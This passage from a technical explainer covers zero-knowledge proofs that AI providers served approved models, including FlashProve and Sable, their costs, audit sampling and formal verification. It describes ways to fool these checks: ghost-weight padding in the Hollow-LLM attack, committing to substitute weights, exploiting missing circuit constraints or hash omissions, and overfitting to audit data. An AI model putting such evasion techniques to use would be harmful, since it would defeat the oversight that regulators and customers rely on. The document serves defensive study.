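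The other uses concern regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for "pacing" the frontier, or limiting how fast the most capable models advance. A regulator enforcing such limits might want to know whether a data centre is running existing models or training new ones on its chips, and whether the models the data centre serves are approved. Razzaq lists both checks among the uses of FlashProve. Anthropic says more cautiously that the proofs could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance, and calls its work so far "intermediate progress".

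Inference proofs alone would not show whether a provider is also running an unapproved model or how busy its chips are. The provider could prove every reply from an approved model while running an unapproved one on other hardware and offering no proofs for it. It may also have needed less computation for the proven replies than the declared architecture suggests.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes collecting the evidence separately. Network taps record what goes into and out of the machines, and inspectors examine random samples of the records, for example to check that a company deploys only models on an approved list. The preferred plan is to examine the samples in a facility with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup, "if and when they mature".

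### Which weights the provider committed to

A commitment contains nothing that links it to a model's name. In the toy model with two weights, a provider that advertises the weights 4 and 2 can commit to 5 and −1 instead. It then answers the prompt (1, 1) with 4 instead of 6, and the proof passes because 4 is the correct answer for the committed weights.

In a *commitment-only deployment*, the verifier knows the commitment but has no independent knowledge of the weights behind it. In a *reference-bound deployment*, someone can check the commitment against weights that the developer has published or an independent party has examined.

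| What the provider does | Commitment-only deployment | Reference-bound deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the weights after committing | The proof fails | The proof fails |
| Commits to a more coarsely quantised version from the start | The proof passes | The commitment doesn't match the reference |
| Commits to a different model with the same architecture | The proof passes | The commitment doesn't match the reference |

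Solberg designed Sable for reference-bound use. A fixed program converts a published model to whole numbers, and the commitment is a hash of the result. Anyone can check the commitment by downloading the model, running the program and comparing hashes.

FlashProve's commitment also has to hide the weights, so an outsider cannot reproduce it without the random numbers the provider used to make it. Each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs, after which the provider has to make a new one. Since both commitments hide the weights, customers cannot tell whether the new one is for the same model unless the provider proves that too.

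If a model's weights are secret, an inspector with access to them could compute the commitment and vouch for it. Customers would have to trust the inspector, but only once per model. Gong and colleagues exclude reference-bound deployments from their attack, which works only if the provider can choose its weights without anyone inspecting them.

Customers can also learn about the weights from how the model behaves. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that a developer run its committed model on a set of test questions, prove each answer, and publish the score with the proofs. Customers could then check that the replies they receive came from the model with that score, without seeing its weights.

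However, the score may not hold for other questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy or fairness. Most certify only how the model behaves on a fixed set of audit data. The paper shows that a provider that prepared its model for the audit could obtain a certificate of more than 99% accuracy for a model that was right less than 30% of the time on new examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, and the weights were the same throughout. The paper proposes a stricter definition of security, under which the certified result must also hold for new data from the same source. An outside evaluator who uses FlashProve to link test results to a commitment faces the same risk if the provider can predict the test.

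### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Both Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model. Solberg compared Sable's version with the original, which uses 16-bit floating-point numbers. On text from Wikipedia, the two ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. If the disagreements were independent, the two versions would agree on every token of a 20-token reply only about 5% of the time. The replies may still be equally good. On two Qwen3 models, the whole-number version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a broad knowledge test and within 1.7 on school mathematics problems. FlashProve's version chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers did not compare the two on complete tasks.

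If a provider serves the whole-number version, the proof covers exactly what customers receive, but the benchmark scores in its advertisements may come from the original. If it serves the original, it can't prove some honest replies, because the whole-number version would have written something else. Song points out that these failures also leak information. Whether a proof exists depends on the hidden intermediate results, so someone who sends enough prompts and notes which ones fail can tell one possible set of weights from another.

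FlashProve-Next avoids the conversion by accepting any floating-point result within a rounding tolerance. A provider can exploit this tolerance with another shortcut, skipping tokens whose attention scores are so low that they hardly affect the result. Song found that on the open model Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew in advance which tokens to skip would save 12–15% of the computation for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. When the proof also covers the sum of the exponentials in each softmax, the savings fall to 6–8% and 19–37%.

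Rounding causes a different problem when the proof is about a general property of the model. In *Azkaban*, Baluta and colleagues (2026) examined zero-knowledge certificates that a neural network is fair or robust. A network is robust if its decision stays the same when its input changes slightly. The methods behind these certificates assume exact real numbers, but the proof system has to use fixed-point numbers. Suppose a network counts as robust if a certain margin never falls below zero, and the true margin is −0.001. At a scale of 256, the margin rounds to 0, and the network is wrongly certified. Baluta and colleagues found that earlier protocols did not account for this difference. Their own system does, by calculating intervals that are certain to contain the exact values. A proof that one reply is correct doesn't have this problem, because its statement is about the rounded numbers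 themselves.

### What the statement has to include

The text a customer types is usually only part of what the model reads. Many services put a hidden *system prompt* before it, with instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden topics. In the basic scheme the whole prompt is public, so the provider would have to reveal these instructions to anyone who checks a proof.

The provider could keep the system prompt secret by moving it into the witness. But unless something fixes the prompt in advance, the provider could then choose a new one for every reply. In the toy model, a provider that secretly chooses 44 as the second number can turn the prompt 3 into the reply 100, since 4·3 + 2·44 = 100. With a language model, the provider could secretly add an instruction to repeat a certain sentence, and get almost any reply it wanted without changing the weights.

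In Song's design, the provider commits to the hidden text in advance. FlashProve-Next has one public identifier for the weights, number formats, system prompts, sampling rule and several other settings, so a provider that secretly lowers the model's reasoning effort fails the check. The proved statement also includes the usage figures that the API returns, such as the number of hidden reasoning tokens. The proof does not show that results from outside tools are true. If a second model summarizes the first one's reasoning, the second model needs its own commitment.

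The statement also has to fix the random seed, or the provider could choose one that favours tokens that begin the name of a sponsor's product. Gong and colleagues assume that a public, committed seed determines all the random choices.

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, tested proofs for reward models, which developers use in training to score other models' replies. An ordinary inference proof leaves details of the service out of the statement it proves. The researchers altered the service details attached to one such proof in six ways, and it remained valid each time. Their own system also checks the identity of the request, the numerical settings and the version of the verifier, and it rejected every substitution they tried. But its proof begins only after the text has been converted to numbers, so it doesn't show that the conversion was correct.

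### Missing equations and predictable random numbers

Cryptographers call the set of equations for a calculation a *circuit*. If one is missing, a false result may satisfy the rest. To show that 100/7 rounds to 14, for example, zkGPT checks that 7·(2·14 − 1), or 189, is at most 2·100, and that 7·(2·14 + 1), or 203, is more than 2·100. If a programmer forgot the second check, the provider could claim that the result is 3, because 7·(2·3 − 1), or 35, is also less than 200.

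An honest provider would never notice this mistake, because its proofs pass with or without the missing inequality. Developers therefore have to test their systems with deliberately false proofs. Song tried 14 kinds of cheating on one version of FlashProve-Next, and the system rejected them all. Solberg went further and proved mathematically that every building block of Sable's circuit allows exactly one result.

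Programming mistakes can defeat even a sound proof system if the faulty code is part of the calculation that the proof certifies. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes an example. Google researchers had published a zero-knowledge proof that they had designed a very efficient quantum circuit, meaning a program for a quantum computer. They concluded that early quantum computers could use it to break a common type of encryption key in as little as nine minutes. Two weeks later Trail of Bits, a security company, published a proof of an even better result. It produced this proof by exploiting several flaws in Google's prover code, not by designing a better circuit. Google has since fixed the code, and its scientific claims still stand.

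Mistakes in the Fiat–Shamir transform can be just as serious. The hash that produces the random numbers has to cover everything the provider could otherwise adjust afterwards. Suppose a programmer left C out of the hash in the matrix example. The provider could then calculate the point (2, 3) in advance, raise the 19 in C to 22 and lower the 50 to 49. At (2, 3), the first change adds 6 to the value and the second subtracts 6, so the false matrix still gives 100 and the proof passes.

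The security analysis of even a correct version assumes that the hash function's outputs are truly random, which nobody can prove about a real hash function. On this assumption, Solberg puts the chance of success at 2⁻¹⁰³ for each attempt at a false Sable proof, including the effect of a small computing puzzle that the provider has to solve each time. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would therefore have about a 2⁻³⁹ chance of succeeding.

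### What a machine-checked proof can settle

Anthropic used its language model, Claude, to help build FlashProve. Constantin reports that because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The verifier for everyday use is a faster C++ program, which gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof.

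The Lean proofs settle whether the security guarantees follow from the protocol's definition and the stated assumptions. This is useful because human readers can easily miss a mistake in such a long argument. But *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof covers only its own model of the system and its own specification. If the Lean definition of the transformer left out layer normalisation, all the theorems could still be correct, but they would be about the wrong calculation. Someone therefore has to compare the Lean definitions with the real model, and Anthropic provides an interactive viewer to help with this.

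In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, describes similar work on another proof system. Dalal used Claude to translate the main theorems from thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments into Lean, and considers the outcome strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review.

The programs that people run may also differ from the protocol in Lean. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The C++ verifier matters most, because a mistake in it could let a false proof through. The prover program hasn't been formally verified, but this doesn't weaken soundness, since a dishonest provider would write its own prover anyway. A mistake in the prover could still reveal the weights or make an honest proof fail.

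Running code can also be verified. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic programs from Rust into Lean and had AI systems prove them correct. Song's 28 files of Lean proofs for FlashProve-Next include verifiers that can run as programs. The proofs do not yet complete the zero-knowledge argument for the design's faster prover.

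Lean is software and can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct because of a bug in a function that cuts out pieces of text. The kernel, the small core of Lean that checks the logic, was not at fault, and a later version fixed the bug.

### What public descriptions get wrong

Gong and colleagues quote two public descriptions that overstate what these proofs show. Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, says in its glossary entry on this kind of proof that the certificate "contains details such as model size and parameters" and confirms that "a certain computation has been done". CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company, similarly describes a system that verifies inference "including details like model size and parameters".

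The statement being proved includes the model's size only because the provider declares an architecture, which fixes the number of weights. An accepted proof shows that the equations hold with a set of weights of that size. It doesn't show that all of those weights affect the reply, since many could be zero. A zero-knowledge proof is supposed to hide the weights' values. Proving that a reply is correct also doesn't prove how much computation produced it, a difference that Gong and colleagues call the *effort gap*.

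## What it costs to produce and check the proofs

A provider that offers proofs has to commit to its model once, then use computing time and memory for every proof. It also has to convert the model to whole numbers, which can make the replies slightly worse. The customer has to download and check each proof. Designs that reduce one of these burdens often increase another. For example, a Sable proof takes far less time to produce than a zkLLM proof but is hundreds of times larger.

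The most important figure for the provider is usually the *proving overhead*, the computing time needed to prove a reply divided by the computing time needed to generate it. With an overhead of 50, a provider that proves every reply needs 50 processors producing proofs for each processor running the model.

### Why proving takes longer than running the model

The sumcheck protocol lets the provider prove that a matrix product is correct in fewer steps than it takes to calculate it. But the provider also has to commit to the intermediate results, look up the rounded ones in tables, and do all the arithmetic in a finite field. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured six proof programs and found that the largest source of overhead varied with the proof system and the length of the text.

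Manufacturers design AI chips to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but zkLLM and zkGPT calculate with numbers of about 254 bits. A processor that works with 32 bits at a time has to split each of these numbers into eight pieces. Multiplying two of these numbers in the ordinary way takes 64 small multiplications, and the processor still has to find the remainder modulo p. Until very recently, proof programs also didn't use the tensor cores, the parts of a graphics processor (GPU) that multiply matrices for AI models.

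The provider also has to commit to far more numbers than the model contains. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable's record contains 600 billion numbers, about 18 for each of the model's weights. Xia and colleagues cite a commitment scheme in which a high-end server processor took 463 seconds to commit to a polynomial with 268 million coefficients and prove its value at a point. Sable's record contains more than 2,000 times as many numbers.

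Memory is also a limit. When Xia and colleagues generated proofs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), a 13-billion-weight model exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte GPU but ran on an 80-gigabyte one. They also found that opening the commitment to the weights took about as long for 64 tokens as for 2,048. This step therefore adds about the same time to a short request as to a long one, unless the provider can spread that time across several requests.

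### Comparing the published figures

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU to prove one pass of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 over 2,048 tokens. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. zkGPT took 21.8 seconds for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on a server without a GPU.

Both systems prove a single pass through the model, while later ones prove a whole generated reply at once. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that proves up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, with proofs that take between 1 and 3.7 seconds to check. Another, zkAgent, takes about 0.30 seconds to prove each generated token on the same model, or two and a half minutes for a 512-token reply.

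Xia and colleagues collected the figures for the first five systems in the table below and warn that they are not directly comparable. The figures for FlashProve and VerInf, an earlier open-source system tested on the same model, come from *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's technical report. The last row comes from Solberg.

| System | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Unit of work | Proving speed |
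|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 GPU | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | One pass, probably over 32 tokens | 21.8 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | Whole generated sequence | Up to 174 tokens per minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | Whole generated sequence | Up to 86 tokens per minute |
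| zkAgent | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | Generated sequence of 512 tokens | 0.30 seconds per token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | One request at a time | 53 tokens per second |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One DGX Spark | One pass over 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each | 223 seconds |
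| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

The times in the last column can't be used to rank the systems because the test conditions differed. zkGPT took 21.8 seconds and zkLLM took 803, but zkGPT's model has about a hundredth as many weights and its text was probably much shorter. Qu and colleagues don't state the length, but Xia and colleagues infer 32 tokens from the matrix sizes. At that length, zkGPT took 0.68 seconds per token, compared with 0.39 for zkLLM. The hardware also differed, since zkLLM ran on a GPU. When Qu and colleagues tested both systems on GPT-2, zkLLM took 15.8 seconds, less than zkGPT.

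Solberg makes a fairer comparison by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses. By this measure, zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token, FlashProve takes 0.56, and Sable takes between 0.48 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Attestable. The best systems therefore became roughly 50 times faster in two years, partly because of newer hardware. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100, and they run faster. Sable also has an easier task than zkLLM and FlashProve because it doesn't hide the weights.

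Some published times are estimates. *NANOZK* gives about two minutes for GPT-2, with twelve machines each proving one of the model's twelve layers. The researchers measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, on ordinary processors, whereas GPT-2 has a width of 768. They estimated GPU times by applying a single speed-up factor to the main cryptographic operation. Proving the layers in parallel shortens the wait, but the twelve layers still take almost 14 minutes of GPU time in total, at the estimated 68 seconds each.

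Splitting a model into parts can also produce many separate proofs, which the customer has to download and check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* merges them into one proof whose size doesn't depend on the size of the model, and applies the method to a version of the DeepSeek model. Merging the proofs takes extra computation. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes another modular design for models that customers reach over the internet.

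### How FlashProve proves a model with 400 billion weights

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. The team converted a published version with 4-bit weights to whole numbers and ran the prover on one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores. The prover handled 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second.

Before it can prove anything, the provider has to commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. According to Pogorelec, one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, assuming batches of 24; the limit is 688,127 batches of any size. Spread over all those requests, the 39 minutes come to about a seventh of a millisecond each. A customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once per commitment and 18.78 megabytes per proof. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, without a GPU.

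VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. The proof filled 93.6 gigabytes, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, longer than producing it. Sun points out that the hardware and the tasks differed. The DGX Spark is a desktop computer and much slower than an H100, but hardware doesn't explain why VerInf's proof was about 5,000 times larger.

FlashProve is fast partly because of the design of the model. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which means that some of its layers contain alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. Each of these layers has 128 of them, and a small component called a router picks one for each token. One further expert processes every token. A token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so the proving work grows mainly with the number of weights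 used. The provider also has to prove that the router picked the right experts, because otherwise the provider could send a token to whichever expert produced the reply it wanted. The proof does not reveal which experts ran.

A 1,024-token request still uses nearly all the weights, because different tokens go to different experts. If the router spread the tokens evenly, each of the 128 experts in a layer would process eight of them. The model takes up 232 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so FlashProve keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and loads them into the GPU a few layers at a time. One GPU is then enough, but the computer needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

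Proving requests in batches saves the most time. A single request takes about 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 takes an average of 9.3 seconds per request, because the GPU works on several at once and the whole batch shares the data used to check the commitment to the weights. Razzaq reports 123 tokens per second for batches of 64, only about 11% more than for batches of 24, and batches of 64 do not run reliably on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Batching also makes customers wait: each one in a batch of 24 gets a proof after almost four minutes.

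Solberg's tests suggest that a mixture of experts saves more proving time in some models than in others. Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token. That is only slightly less than the 92.5 seconds it took for Qwen2.5, which uses all of its 32.5 billion weights for each token. Solberg attributes this partly to attention and to the commitment, neither of which shrinks when a token uses fewer experts.

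### What the overhead includes

The team measured FlashProve's overhead against an 8-bit version of Maverick running on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Proving the batch of 24 requests took 72 times as much GPU time as processing them with vLLM. The ratio was 94 at the heaviest load tested. Constantin gives the range as 70 to 95.

These ratios compare proving with *prefill* alone, the single pass in which the model reads a prompt. Writing the reply takes longer per token because each token needs a separate pass. In Solberg's tests, the serving program SGLang took 0.46 seconds to read 4,096 tokens but about 0.6 seconds to write the next 15. For a service that writes long replies, the ratio of proving time to total serving time would therefore be lower than 72.

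The overhead also depends on how fast the provider could have served the reply. Sable's 92.5-second proof took 50 times as long as generating the same text with Solberg's own serving program, which runs the whole-number model. It took about 90 times as long as generating the text with SGLang and an 8-bit floating-point model, and about 200 times as long as SGLang's prefill alone. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the proof took only 17 times as long as generating the reply, mainly because Solberg's program generates text slowly with that model. It took 41 times as long as prefill alone.

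FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens per second includes every token in the request, although the standard proof checks only the one that follows the prompt. When the team instead checked every token of a stored reply, proving took no measurably longer, but the rate was only 39.1 checked tokens per second because the prompt took up about two thirds of each request.

One use Anthropic suggests is for a company to prove, before releasing new code, that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security flaws in it and found none. At 110 tokens per second, the proofs would take about two and a half hours on one H100. If only reply tokens counted towards the million, they would take about seven hours.

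FlashProve can't yet prove one long search, because the prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. A million tokens would cover about a thousand separate attempts, each limited to a short piece of code and a short answer.

Longer texts take longer to prove per token because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Solberg measured this with 16,384 tokens, which Sable took 253 seconds to prove as four separate texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove as a single text. Attention made up about half of the work for the single text. A single text of 32,768 tokens did not fit in the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory.

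### What the customer has to download and check

zkLLM's proofs are small because its commitments use elliptic curves. FlashProve and Sable use hash functions instead, which allow them to calculate with smaller numbers and should also withstand attacks by quantum computers. Their proofs are much larger. A Sable proof takes up about 140 megabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens and 360 for one of 16,384. Attestable's are between about 5 and 8 megabytes.

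Even FlashProve's 18.78-megabyte proof is large compared with a reply that may contain only a few kilobytes of text. A provider that sent a proof with each of a million daily replies would transmit almost 19 terabytes of proofs a day. Customers might not need to download every proof, since an auditor could check them on behalf of many customers.

An auditor would need little computing power to check the proofs. Checking one FlashProve proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads, so the auditor should check many proofs at the same time, one per thread. If the threads don't slow one another down, three of them can keep up with an H100 that produces 24 proofs every 223 seconds. Sable's verifier takes 19 seconds on one processor core for a text of 4,096 tokens and 40 seconds for one of 16,384 tokens.

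Proofs also arrive late. FlashProve is designed for a provider that sends the reply immediately and proves it afterwards on separate hardware. As 孙 notes, a customer may act on a malicious reply before the proof reveals a problem, and checking a reply later cannot undo a leak of information. The delay matters most for agents, which may carry out an instruction within seconds.

### The cost of serving a whole-number model

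Converting the model to whole numbers affects every reply, including those that nobody checks, because the proof only works for replies from the converted model. One drawback is lower accuracy. On text from Wikipedia, Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had a *perplexity* 8.3% higher than the original. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token, and lower is better.

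About a third of that increase came from storing the queries and keys in the attention step as 8-bit numbers. Solberg changed how the scale is divided between queries and keys, which removed 53% of the gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B without adding computation to the proofs. Much of the gap may therefore come from particular choices in the conversion, which developers can still improve.

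Whole-number models may also run more slowly, since developers have spent years optimising the floating-point versions. Solberg's program took 1.86 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and write 16 more, while SGLang took about 1.06 seconds for nearly the same work. If a provider had to switch from SGLang to Solberg's program, its serving costs would rise by about 75%, not counting the cost of producing proofs.

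### Proving only a sample of replies

Few providers could afford to prove every reply at 72 times the cost of serving it. It is cheaper for the verifier to demand proofs for a random sample of replies, whose share of the total is the *audit rate*. The extra cost is the audit rate times the overhead, so an audit rate of 1% at an overhead of 72 adds 72% to the serving bill.

Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for a share s of its replies, and the verifier audits a share a, chosen at random. Each reply then has a probability of s·a of being both swapped and audited. The chance of at least one catch in n replies is

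```
1 − (1 − s·a)ⁿ
```

If the provider swaps 10% of replies and the verifier audits 1%, s·a is 0.001. Over 1,000 replies, the chance of catching at least one swap is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table below shows how cost and detection change with the audit rate at this swap rate.

| Audit rate | Added to the serving bill | Chance of a catch in 1,000 replies | Chance of a catch in 10,000 replies |
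|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 72% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 720% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Low audit rates work well for large services. At a million replies per day, auditing 0.1% means 1,000 audits. If the provider swaps 10% of its replies, about 100 of those audits would find a swapped one. FlashProve could produce all 1,000 proofs in about 2.6 hours on one H100. A customer who receives only 200 replies from the same provider and audits 1% of them has an 18% chance of catching a swap. Small customers would therefore do better to share their audit results or use a common auditor.

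At an audit rate of 1%, a provider sends an average of 99 swapped replies before an audit catches one, however rarely it swaps. If each swap saves one cent, the provider saves about a dollar before it is caught. Even a modest penalty would make swapping unprofitable, as long as the provider has to pay it.

The verifier must choose the sample unpredictably and only after the provider has sent the replies. Otherwise the provider could use the real model for just those replies. The verifier also has to treat a missing proof as a failed one, or the provider could claim to have lost the records of any reply it didn't want to prove.

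Audit results are harder to interpret when some honest replies can't be proved. Suppose a provider serves the floating-point model and can't prove 2% of its honest replies. In 1,000 audits, the verifier should expect about 20 failures, give or take 4 or 5. If the provider also takes 10% of its replies from a different model, there will be about 118 failures, which is easy to notice. If it does so for only 1%, there will be about 30, which could still be chance.

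No audit rate, not even 100%, exposes a provider that committed to a cheaper model from the start.

### Proving only parts of a computation

A verifier can also demand a proof for every reply but have the provider prove only random parts of the computation, as FlashProve-Next does. To detect cheating in half of the computation, Song uses 105 samples from each of three categories, or 315 in all. Detecting cheating in a tenth of it with the same certainty takes 691 samples per category, because 0.9⁶⁹¹ is about as small as 0.5¹⁰⁵, so the provider has to do roughly 6.6 times as much work.

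Sampling has not yet made these proofs fast. Song's program took 450 seconds on a GPU for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 600 million weights, even with 153 samples and a weaker guarantee. The provider still has to commit to a record of the whole run and prove the samples in zero knowledge.

Another protocol takes much less computation because it doesn't express the whole calculation as equations. The provider records the intermediate results of the run (the *trace*) and commits to them with a *Merkle tree*. To build the tree, it hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left. Changing any entry would change that final hash. The provider can open one entry by revealing it along with one hash from each level of the tree. For a trace of 600 billion entries, that is 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes at 32 bytes each.

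The verifier then follows a random path from the reply back to the prompt. In outline, it picks a number in the output, asks the provider to open the numbers the model calculated it from, and checks that step. It then picks one of those numbers and repeats the check one layer back. Because the provider only has to hash and open entries, proving time can fall from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are somewhat larger.

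Following a path works better than checking scattered entries. If a provider invents all the results of one layer in a model with 32 layers of equal size, a randomly chosen entry has a 1 in 32 chance of falling in that layer, while every path passes through it.

A single false entry would almost certainly make a full proof fail, but this protocol checks only the entries on a path and can miss it. If 1% of the entries in a layer are false and every entry is equally likely to lie on the path, one path finds a false entry 1% of the time, and it takes about 300 paths to raise the chance to 95%. The protocol is therefore secure only if using a different model changes many entries in the trace and the provider can't confine those changes to entries that the paths seldom reach.

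The verifier, or a public source of random numbers, must also pick the path after the provider has committed to the trace. Otherwise the provider can test false traces in private until one passes. Retrying is hopeless against a full proof, but if checking a path detects a false trace 90% of the time, the provider needs only about ten attempts.

Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating when a provider answers many requests and is penalized if caught. If each check catches a false trace half the time, a provider that cheats in ten checked replies has less than a 0.1% chance of going undetected.

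## How a proof can pass with layers that do nothing

A provider that commits to a cheaper model from the start passes every audit. But if that model has the declared architecture, running it takes as many multiplications as running the advertised one. A model with half as many layers would take far fewer, but its weights don't seem to fit the declared architecture, since a twelve-layer architecture needs twelve layers of weights.

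In Gong and colleagues' Hollow-LLM attack, the provider makes a small model fit a larger architecture by filling the missing layers with *ghost weights*, which have no effect on the result. The provider commits to the whole set of weights, answers customers with the small model, and can still prove every reply under the large architecture. Qu and colleagues had presented zkGPT as a remedy against providers that secretly deploy smaller models to cut costs, but when Gong and colleagues tested their attack on zkGPT's proving procedure, the proofs passed.

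### What the provider does

Suppose a provider has a six-layer model with a width of 512 and wants to sell it as a twelve-layer model. The six-layer model is the *served model* and the twelve-layer one is the *declared model*. Gong and colleagues call them the inner and the outer model.

Before the service opens, the provider copies the six layers into the first six places of the declared architecture and fills the other six with ghost weights, which requires no training. The provider then publishes the architecture and a commitment to all twelve layers.

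When a customer sends a prompt, the provider runs only the six-layer model and returns the reply immediately. If an auditor later picks that reply, the provider prepares the record of a twelve-layer run on the same prompt and produces a proof with the ordinary proving program.

The provider can choose only which weights to commit to. The verifier's program contains the declared architecture, so a record with only six layers would fail. The commitment is binding, so the provider cannot commit to a genuine twelve-layer model and substitute other weights at the audit. Nor can it commit to that model and serve an unrelated six-layer one, because the two would give different replies and the audit would fail.

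The provider can choose the weights freely only in a commitment-only deployment, since ghost weights would not match a reference. The attack also assumes that the verifier sees only the prompt, the reply and the proof, with no measurements from the provider's machines.

When Gong and colleagues wrote the paper, they knew of no company that sold replies with real-time proofs. They therefore describe a weakness in a planned kind of service, not an actual fraud. But the arrangement they assume is the usual one, and Anthropic has since adopted it for FlashProve.

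### Why the proof is still sound

The toy model from the first section has the architecture y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the provider commits to the weights 4 and 0. The reply to the prompt (3, 1) is then 4·3 + 0·1 = 12. Because the provider knows the second weight is 0, it can ignore x₂ and calculate 4·3, which takes one multiplication instead of two multiplications and an addition. The proof still passes, because the statement being proved is that weights matching the commitment turn (3, 1) into 12 under this formula, which is true.

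If the provider had committed to 4 and 2 and left out the second term to save work, it would also have returned 12. But the correct reply for those weights is 14, so the statement would be false and the proof would fail. The proof therefore stops a provider from taking shortcuts that change the result, but not from choosing weights for which the shortcut gives the right result.

Knowledge soundness also holds, because a witness extracted from the dishonest provider would be twelve layers of weights, six of them all zeros, that match the commitment and produce the reply. A better proof system of the same kind would accept the same proofs, because the customer has misunderstood what the statement means.

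The statement being proved does not require a minimum amount of work. Even Solberg's formal definition for Sable, which also covers random sampling and the stopping rule, only sets conditions on the result.

### The effort gap and easy witnesses

The effort gap arises because a customer who knows the declared architecture can count the operations in one pass through the model and may assume the provider performed them all. An accepted proof shows that the reply equals the output of that calculation, but the provider may have obtained it with fewer operations.

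Even for a single matrix product C = AB, the provider can skip the multiplication if A or B contains only zeros, because C is then all zeros too. The sumcheck protocol still accepts C, since it checks whether C equals AB, regardless of how the provider obtained it.

Honest providers also depend on this freedom, because they generate a reply one token at a time but prove a single pass over the whole text.

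Gong and colleagues describe ghost weights as *easy witnesses*, a term from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In that field, NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however hard it was to find. A proof of inference shows that the provider has a solution to one such problem, namely a set of weights that fits the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

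*In search of an easy witness*, a 2002 paper by Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson, calls a very long witness easy if it has a short description, so that a small circuit can calculate any bit of it from the bit's position. Complexity theorists use the idea to prove that certain problems have no small circuits. Gong and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a witness that satisfies all the equations but requires much less computation than the size of the circuit suggests. The weights in the added layers are easy in both senses, because every one that matters is 0 and the prover doesn't have to multiply by them. The weights of the six working layers need not have a short description.

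Making people prove that they have done work is a separate problem, familiar to cryptocurrency designers. In *Proof of necessary work* (2023), Kattis and Bonneau proposed a currency in which the puzzle participants race to solve is producing a proof. A participant with a shortcut would have an unfair advantage, so the design has to limit shortcuts as well as wrong answers, whereas the proofs for language models were designed only to rule out wrong answers.

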